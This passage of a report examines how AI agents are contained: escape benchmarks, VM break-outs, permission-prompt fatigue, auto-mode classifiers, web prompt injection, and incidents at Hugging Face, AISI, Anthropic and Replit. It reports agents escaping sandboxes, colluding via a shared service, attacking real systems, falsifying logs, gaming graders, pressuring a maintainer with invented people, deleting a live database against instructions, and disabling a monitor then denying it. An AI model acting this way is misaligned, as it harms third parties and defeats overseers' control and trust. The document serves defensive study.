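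Those results were out of date within two months. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task. It had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the earlier models, so the comparison overstates how much the models improved. The sandbox crashed during each of its 14 failed attempts. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and stop the agent in practice. That is reasonable if someone is monitoring the sandbox, but not if the sandbox simply restarts and gives the agent another try.

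The benchmark compares badly configured containers with ones that have older software flaws. None of its containers is both correctly configured and fully patched, so it can't show how often a model would escape from one that is. It does show that careful configuration removes the escapes that are easiest for a model, and that preventing the rest requires patching software promptly. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating a plain Docker container as insufficient by default.

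The models also escaped in four ways the researchers had not intended, some of which relied on default login details left in the virtual machine. This sandbox's builders specialised in escapes and still left gaps, which is a reason to have someone else test a sandbox.

### Virtual machines against a model skilled at hacking

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test of the stronger boundary, a virtual machine. An engineer at the security company had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with advanced hacking ability, and told it to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The engineer improved the defences after each round.

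| Setup | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtual machine on a host missing recent fixes | The host crashed after about an hour |
| Host updated with all the fixes its Linux distribution offered | The model escaped, using flaws already public elsewhere |
| Virtual machine software rebuilt from the newest source | The model escaped, using several previously unknown flaws |
| Firecracker | The host crashed, but the model did not escape |

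Trail of Bits counts three escapes. The first is better described as a near miss, because the attack crashed the computer before it worked, although the engineer had no doubt that the model would have succeeded with more revision. In the second round, the computer's owner had installed every available update, but it was still vulnerable because fixes had not yet reached its distribution. In the third, no update existed for some of the flaws. The model worked for around twelve hours with little human help.

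Some features of the setup made escape easier. The computer ran an older Linux distribution with certain hardware protections turned off. The agent started outside the virtual machine and connected to it, which may have given it information about the host that a confined agent would lack. It was also told to escape, while most agents are given other tasks. One engineer's test of one computer can't provide an escape rate, but it does show that a virtual machine can't be assumed to contain every agent.

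In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) endorsed the result, writing "It won't work". Several readers disagreed about what had failed. One replied that virtual machines were never meant to be sandboxes, and another that agents can be contained but the experimenters had used the wrong tools. The Firecracker result gives these readers some support. Trail of Bits itself recommends a hypervisor of that kind, along with narrow privileges, logging, active monitoring, a time limit and a clean environment for each use, but it warns that the model might have escaped from Firecracker with more time.

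### What a passed test leaves open

A model that fails to escape may not have tried for long enough. Marchand and colleagues found that, averaged over many weaknesses, success rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget. On a single weakness, however, a model may make no progress at one budget and succeed at a larger one. They warn against treating a weakness as out of reach because a model with a small budget did not exploit it.

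Marchand and colleagues made only five attempts at each task with each model, which adds to the uncertainty. A model with a true success rate of 45% would still fail all five attempts about 5% of the time.

A test also applies only to the sandbox as it was when tested. Somebody may later add a mount or permit another host, and researchers may publish a flaw in the kernel. The sandbox in use may never have matched its design. When Anthropic examined its own evaluations, it found that models had used configuration mistakes but had not broken through a sandbox boundary. A test of the hypervisor would have missed those mistakes. Anthropic has since introduced checks that a sandbox is sealed where it is supposed to be.

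An agent can also do damage without escaping its sandbox. The industry group CoSAI distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. It describes an agent that was limited in which part of a service it could call but not in whose reservation it could act on. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) recounts research published by Pillar Security in July 2026, which found that programs outside a sandbox may later trust files that an agent wrote inside it.

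### Whether a model tries to leave

In the escape tests, the model is told to get out. An agent with an ordinary task may never look for a weakness, or may find one and not use it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures how agents behave during ordinary tasks.

Siren gives an agent a routine software task in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, which include containers, gVisor and virtual machines. Something useful, such as a credential or a file that would make the task easier, is just outside the sandbox. The prompt never permits the agent to leave, but it may mention a deadline or encourage a thorough search. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic ran six of its models through Siren's more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards its products use.

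The results separate reaching outside from what Anthropic calls misaligned use, which means using something from outside in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the figures:

| Models | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series | 21–32% | 0.6–1.6% |
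| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 25.8% |

The newer models still leave the sandbox fairly often when there is a way out, but they seldom do anything clearly unacceptable once outside. For someone relying on the sandbox, how often they leave (the first column) matters more. Even an agent that only looks around outside has shown that the boundary doesn't hold, and it may have read something private. Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models behave better. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the company considers training on boundaries a likely contributor.

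The models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic named the type of sandbox in the prompt and added six explicit rules, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the agent hadn't been given. For the newer models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six percentage points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when Anthropic removed wording that gave the model wide control of its machine, or that asked for an exhaustive search and an account of everything it had examined. Developers use such wording to make agents more diligent, so many probably weaken their own sandboxes without realising it.

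A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also reduced how often models reached outside it, by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic then combined the rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three in place, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

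These findings count against hiding the sandbox from the agent, as the first version of Cowork did. An agent can't respect a boundary it doesn't know about. Hiding the sandbox may not work anyway, because AISI has seen signs that sandboxed agents can gather information about their surroundings, and notes that even an unusually empty environment can show an agent that it is being tested.

Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall" goes too far, because the sandboxes in Siren had deliberate holes and the rules were never compared with a working sandbox. The rules also work by influencing the model, and in these scenarios the temptation to break them came from the task, not from an attacker telling the model to ignore them. Anthropic says the rates do not carry over to real use and that the measures are no substitute for configuring and patching the sandbox. Still, adding a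 sentence to the prompt takes almost no effort, and it covers the case where a sandbox has a hole that nobody has found.

### Separate sandboxes, shared services

These tests all examine the boundary around one agent. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), by the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green, considers what happens when many agents each have their own boundary. It starts with the OpenAI agents that later broke into the company Hugging Face. They ran in separate sandboxes, and their only permitted route to the network was a shared service that stored software packages. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another on this service, and used it to divide up work.

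Green's argument can be put in four steps:

1. A useful agent needs some service outside its sandbox.
2. If one agent can write to that service and another can read from it, the two can communicate, however strong their sandboxes are.
3. Agents act on instructions they find in what they read, so a message from one can change what another does. This happened with the package service.
4. If the message also gets its reader to pass it on, it can spread from agent to agent.

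A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Green describes "the two halves of a worm" as a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next. Both halves also exist in personal assistants, where email, team chat and shared documents take the place of the package service. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but at the end of September 2026 he had not seen one in the wild.

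The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the OpenAI agents carried them out. They also match Parisel's map of influence, in which one agent can influence another by writing to something the other reads. The fourth step is a prediction about a different setting, where agents belong to different people, run on different models and have different filters. A message that works on one agent may fail on another, and a worm spreads only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average.

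The opposing view is that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly built and that better engineering would have fixed the problem. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quoted in July, thought that even a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in this way with the right tools, and that it was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends controlling every place where an agent can write lasting data, separating permission to read from permission to write, limiting credentials to the current operation, and comparing activity across runs. Docker has an interest in this answer because it sells products for isolating agents, but the measures do address Green's second step. Agents that install packages need to read from the package service but rarely need to write to it. If a separate process fills the store and the agents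 can only read it, they can't use its contents to leave each other notes.

This reply works for services that agents only have to read. It works much less well for an assistant whose job is to answer email, because the job requires writing to other people. Better sandboxes can't close that channel, so the protection has to come from the receiving side. An agent's permissions should drop when it reads a message from outside, even if the sender is a colleague's assistant.

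## Measurements from agents in daily use

When an agent's job needs an open channel such as email, a developer can add an independent check by having a person approve each action before the harness carries it out. Companies that run agents can count how often people approve, with far more users than any experiment has. But usage records don't include people's reasons, and a successful attack that nobody noticed looks like ordinary work. Anthropic publishes detailed figures for Claude Code, but companies that publish nothing may have quite different users.

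### How often people approve

Claude Code at first let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these prompts and showed signs of fatigue within weeks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permit any command in a programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

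Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong, but few of the common reasons for interrupting concern security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

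Among agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks, compared with 67% in complex ones. Claude labeled the calls using the text around each one, so the figures don't account for any review that happens elsewhere in a customer's system.

### Does a high approval rate mean carelessness?

Most approval prompts concern harmless, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. When Claude Code presents users with a plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

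Suppose that one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and that users reject 3% of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons, such as having a better idea. A user who catches every dangerous command then approves 96.9% of prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.0%. Telling these users apart requires knowing which prompts were dangerous and whether each user approved them. Records of how long users looked at each prompt, and of what happened after they approved it, would also help.

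Anthropic got some of this information by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. It gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated reviewer.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
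| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so those commands were also harder than average for people to catch. Having the testers review them would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The test is also better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, their own files were not at risk, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful.

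Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task, so the difference could come from the tasks rather than the reviewer.

### Fewer prompts through a sandbox

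To reduce fatigue from permission prompts, Anthropic first introduced a process sandbox where the agent could work largely without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts by 84%, but doesn't say how many users or what period the figure covers.

The 84% figure measures convenience. Whether users are safer depends on whether the sandbox blocks the actions they would have refused. Users may read the remaining prompts more carefully because there are fewer of them. An experiment could test this by comparing how often people catch planted commands with and without the sandbox.

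### An automated reviewer

Auto mode replaces most of the remaining prompts with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. The harness allows some actions without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project.
2. It sends other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to a classifier built on a Claude model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
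3. The classifier makes a quick, cautious decision. If that decision is to block, it considers the action again with written reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user.

The second step keeps the agent's justification for its action, and any text planted in a web page, from reaching the reviewer directly. Anthropic's filter on tool results adds a warning to any result that looks like it contains a prompt injection.

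The claim that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from a test on only 52 real cases, which Anthropic collected from its employees' sessions. An action is overeager if the model is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 (17%), and with so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, because it includes only those that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

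In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The false-denial rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The quick first decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, but it missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. The second check therefore reduces wrongful blocks but lets more overeager actions through. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had turned all checks off, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

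The commands in the test with paid testers were clearly dangerous, whereas overeager actions tend to look like reasonable work, so the 89% from that test does not replace the 83%. Two outside tests are more informative about later changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

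In the other test, the company Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode's reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer. The benefit of a reviewer is easier to measure on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Codex's automated review reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to either reviewer.

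In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Some customers still keep people involved in sensitive work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's own account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who returns to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. About 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a denial. The team takes this as a sign that auto mode's reviewer is useful, but the figure does not separate correct denials from mistaken ones.

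### Skills that do more than the task needs

Before a person or a model approves an agent's action, developers have already chosen what to build into its tools. Many agents load "skills", which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a certain kind of job. Anyone can publish a skill. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many published skills violate least privilege.

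They collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces, and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and packages that were no longer available. Their system examined each skill as follows:

1. It mapped the actions in the skill's instructions and scripts, and picked out those that seemed to go beyond its stated purpose.
2. A language model wrote realistic user requests that would lead to each suspicious action.
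3. The system ran the skill on each request twice, once as published and once with the suspicious action removed.
4. A model judged whether the request had authorised the action, and whether the task still succeeded without it.

Just under 10% of the skills (6,590) had at least one excessive action, meaning one that was unauthorised or unnecessary. For example, a skill called "deep-work" charts the user's working hours. It also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account, and to collect details of the computer and its command history to send out.

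In a test on 200 human-labelled skills, the system found 95 of the 100 excessive ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 clean ones. At that error rate, more than half of the 6,590 skills it flagged across the whole collection could be false alarms, because clean skills are much more common than excessive ones. Wu and colleagues therefore checked 300 of the flagged skills by hand and estimated that about 94% of the flags were correct. The 10% figure depends much more on this check than on the labelled test.

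In 84% of the flagged skills, at least some of the excess was in the written instructions, where a scanner that reads only code would miss it. But the count gives equal weight to popular skills and ones nobody installs, and it doesn't distinguish hostile publishers from careless ones. It also measures what agents would do if people used these skills, not how often agents have done it.

### Tool servers with open access

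There is less evidence about the servers that supply agents with tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Chu summarises a study by Hou and colleagues of hundreds of open-source MCP servers. A third of the servers let their tools contact any network address (no egress control), and 43% had flaws that could let an attacker run commands through a tool's inputs. Chu calls these figures preliminary. Like the skills data, they describe software as published, and a company may run such a server behind its own network limits.

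Chu also reports that Liu and colleagues found 47 malicious servers on public registries that stole credentials, ran an attacker's code or secretly altered tool results.

### Planted instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) looked for planted instructions on real websites, but did not test whether any deployed agent had obeyed them. Chu nonetheless describes it as a study of live deployments that confirms the attack is prevalent in production.

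The researchers searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses in an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches, partly by hand, to remove articles and tutorials about the technique. This left 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Adding pages from two search services for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages.

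Website operators had placed 78% of the instructions on their own sites, often to disrupt or detect programs that copy their content. A single instruction could have several aims. About 8,900 tried to disrupt the model, for example by making it output random numbers, about 4,100 tried to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 1,500 promoted a product, source or job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or a system prompt. About 87% of all the instructions were invisible to human visitors, so a person supervising a browsing agent would usually not notice them.

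Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, each in four formats. The models followed the instructions in about 1.6% of the 5,200 runs. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that a passage was hidden. Some rates for other formats are misleadingly low because the page was too long for the model to produce a usable answer. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction but still followed it.

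These rates are not comparable with those from attack tests, which use text that people have refined until it works. The models had no tools, so following a planted instruction could only spoil a summary. The search could find only wording that the researchers already knew, in English and on public pages. It would miss carefully phrased attacks, instructions in emails, and pages that show their instructions only to AI agents. The true number of planted instructions is higher, and the missed ones may well be more dangerous.

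The number may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google report that malicious injections in the same public archive rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Finding out how many agents have acted on such text would require comparing the pages with records of what agents read and did next, which the companies that run the agents hold.

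## What incident reports show

Companies and public bodies sometimes publish their own incident reports after an agent causes harm or nearly does. Unlike any benchmark, a good report traces one failure through every layer of protection, from the first warning to the repair.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report OpenAI later published, the problem began in May. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release it. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally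 block dangerous hacking.

Each agent had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them connect to one internal service, which stored copies of packages. Many agents shared a single credential that let them write to the service as well as read from it.

During a training run on 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. This didn't require exploiting any flaw. By 26 May they had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet through it.

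OpenAI had three warnings before the intrusion:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before.
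- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overwhelmed the service, responders discovered the takeover. They shut the service down, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaw. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again minutes after midnight on 8 July. The repair had fixed particular flaws but still left agents a way out through a shared service. Removing the credential didn't stop the messages either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents could leave them using only the permissions needed to install packages. This supports Green's argument that a shared service can connect agents in separate sandboxes.

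METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agents reached, and who noticed

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a single machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems.

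Hugging Face's own defaults failed too. Its servers process datasets that anyone can upload, and a malicious dataset made them run the attacker's code, which is a failure of input validation. The machines also held credentials for other systems, so each machine the agents took over gave them a way into more. Narrow permissions helped in some places. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a machine's temporary credential and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its broader requests.

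Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company checked that the software it distributes was clean. Agents proposed a change to its private code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Because the attack had spread over a weekend, the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day.

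Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anyone. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, when agents moved into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion because credentials in files they had stored matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

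While responding to the incident, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safety filters wrongly blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, the same difficulty that Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's proof describes. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers.

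### Attempts to mislead the graders

The agents attacked Hugging Face to score well on ExploitGym. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. According to METR, the agents could already produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had not built this check.

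Agents tried to alter or erase parts of their own records. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. METR, however, found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of the records it examined. All of them looked like trials and were easy to spot, but METR can't rule out that a more ambitious attempt succeeded. An investigator who has only the agent's record of events therefore needs another way to confirm it.

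Fooling a grader during training can do more lasting damage, because training on the reward makes similar behaviour more likely in later tasks. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program it couldn't see. It used a flaw in the setup to access the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

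Tasks that may have had no solution made matters worse. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. A company can remove impossible tasks from a benchmark, but users will still ask agents to do things that are impossible with the access provided.

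### Multiple and independent controls

OpenAI concludes that every security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit attacks. The events of 9 July show why the independence of controls matters more than their number. An agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. A separate network control blocked the connection, but the agent then went through the package service, which had a path to the outside that this control did not block. In terms of the *SAGE* bound, the service was a shared cause of failure, so more controls that trusted it would have added no protection.

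Detection was not fully independent either. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's storage, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had just raised the alert.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and limits their network access in two separate layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also expanding its use of monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

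An earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue. Under a new rule that addresses this more directly, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This moves the burden of proof from those who want to stop the activity to those who want to continue it, and applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to alert response.

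### AISI's open internet connection

In the same month, agents at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations without leaving their sandboxes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, and none tried to break out. But AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total, across 10 of the runs.

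Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in 21% of runs. One agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

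In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The project required a human maintainer's approval, and the agent attacked this separation of duties by inventing several people and using them to pressure the maintainer to accept the change. It also planted instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to read and follow them, which makes it a source of indirect prompt injection as well as a possible victim.

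Other people's precautions prevented the worst outcomes. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The monitoring caught the behaviour only because the agent had used an unusual route. Nobody had set up monitoring to follow the evaluation itself as it ran.

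The missing default was egress control. Downloading tools requires access to certain sites, but not the ability to open accounts or message strangers. AISI already used detailed network limits in all its other evaluations. It now requires a justification for any internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

Some of the prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task. Faulty prompts don't explain all the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. Anthropic's Siren results suggest that such an instruction would have helped, though nothing would have enforced it. AISI can't tell when the agent understood that its actions were real, but a network limit would have blocked them whether or not it did.

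### Failures in Anthropic's products

Anthropic describes failures in products that customers use. Before Claude Code works in a folder, it asks whether the user trusts its contents. Earlier versions read the project's settings before asking, and those settings could contain commands to run at startup. A developer who opened a stranger's project just to review it could therefore trigger the stranger's commands before answering. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws of this general kind through Anthropic's disclosure programme.

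Claude Code's original design had a check, but input from the project folder could take effect before it. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or acts on a project's settings. A model better at resisting injection would not have helped, because the harness ran the commands without calling the model.

A second failure was a leak from Claude Cowork through an approved domain. Cowork's list of permitted addresses included Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a file planted in the user's folder could get the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on the same service. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

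Anthropic's fix narrows the permission. A new proxy passes a request to the service only if the request carries the token issued for that session, so a request using someone else's account fails. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests. An agent that gained full control of the machine might therefore be able to switch the proxy off.

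In the third case, a researcher running an exercise tricked an employee into running a hostile prompt, which came in a February 2026 email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

With 25 runs, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. The test involved only one employee, so it doesn't measure how often employees fall for such emails. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, namely keeping the credentials where the agent can't read them and blocking the outgoing request regardless of who asked for it.

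During the investigation, staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. This created a small risk because, as someone then pointed out, some internal agents read Slack. Staff added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What agents reported afterwards

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. When Lemkin asked, the agent said it had deleted the database and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it recovered the data.

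Only an instruction protected the live database. The agent needed a database for development, but it did not need permission to delete the live one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases. The backup limited the harm, but Lemkin benefited from it only because he did not rely on what the agent told him.

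Self-attribution bias can't explain that mistake, because the agent made the damage sound worse than it was. An agent's report of its own actions can evidently overstate the damage as well as understate it. False reassurance is more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop looking. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its coding agents had removed its own monitor and then told the programmer it hadn't.

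### The cases by default

The table shows how each default figured in each case. A dash means that the default played no clear part.

| Case | Least privilege | Isolation and egress control | Input validation | Non-self-grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents could write to a service they only needed to read | The package service gave agents a way out | Hugging Face's servers ran code from an uploaded dataset | Agents tried to alter the records of their runs |
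| AISI evaluation | Agents could contact anyone, though they only needed tools | The sandbox held, but the internet was open | – | A maintainer refused the agent's code |
| Claude Code settings | – | – | Settings took effect before the user trusted the folder | – |
| Cowork leak | Agents could upload to any account on the service | The proxy checked only the destination | Hostile instructions sat in an ordinary file | – |
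| Phishing test | The agent could read credentials it didn't need | Nothing blocked the outgoing request | The hostile prompt came from the user | – |
| Replit database | The agent could delete live data | Development and live data were not separate | – | The restore function disproved the agent's report |
| Removed monitor | The agent could remove its own monitor | – | – | The agent's denial was false |

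Unneeded access contributed to six of the seven cases. Most of those six lacked a limit on what the agent could do with a tool or address, such as letting it read but not write, or upload to only one account, rather than a limit on access to the tool or address itself. The attacks that still succeeded in Alhindi's study had the same cause.

The two organisations running agents in evaluations detected the problem through their own monitoring, but only after days of activity. Outsiders found the product flaws, and a user dealt with the deleted database.

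### No denominator

A collection of incidents can't show how often agents fail, because it leaves out the agents that had the same access and caused no trouble. It also can't show how much a default helps. If 80 of 100 reported incidents involved shared credentials, and 80% of all agents shared credentials, the incidents would not be evidence against sharing, because agents that shared credentials would be no more likely than others to appear in a report.

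AISI gives the number of runs, and METR gives a rough number of agents. These figures describe particular models on particular tasks, so they don't help a company estimate the chance that its own agent will misuse a package service this year.

### Selective disclosure

The organisation that had the incident usually decides what to publish and when. Fortune (2026) reported that when Hugging Face released a 23-page account in late July, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post and promised more after an internal review. Companies that disclose incidents may look less secure than companies that don't, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to a company's security.

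Outside investigation helps, within limits. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, which covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says its report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its findings.

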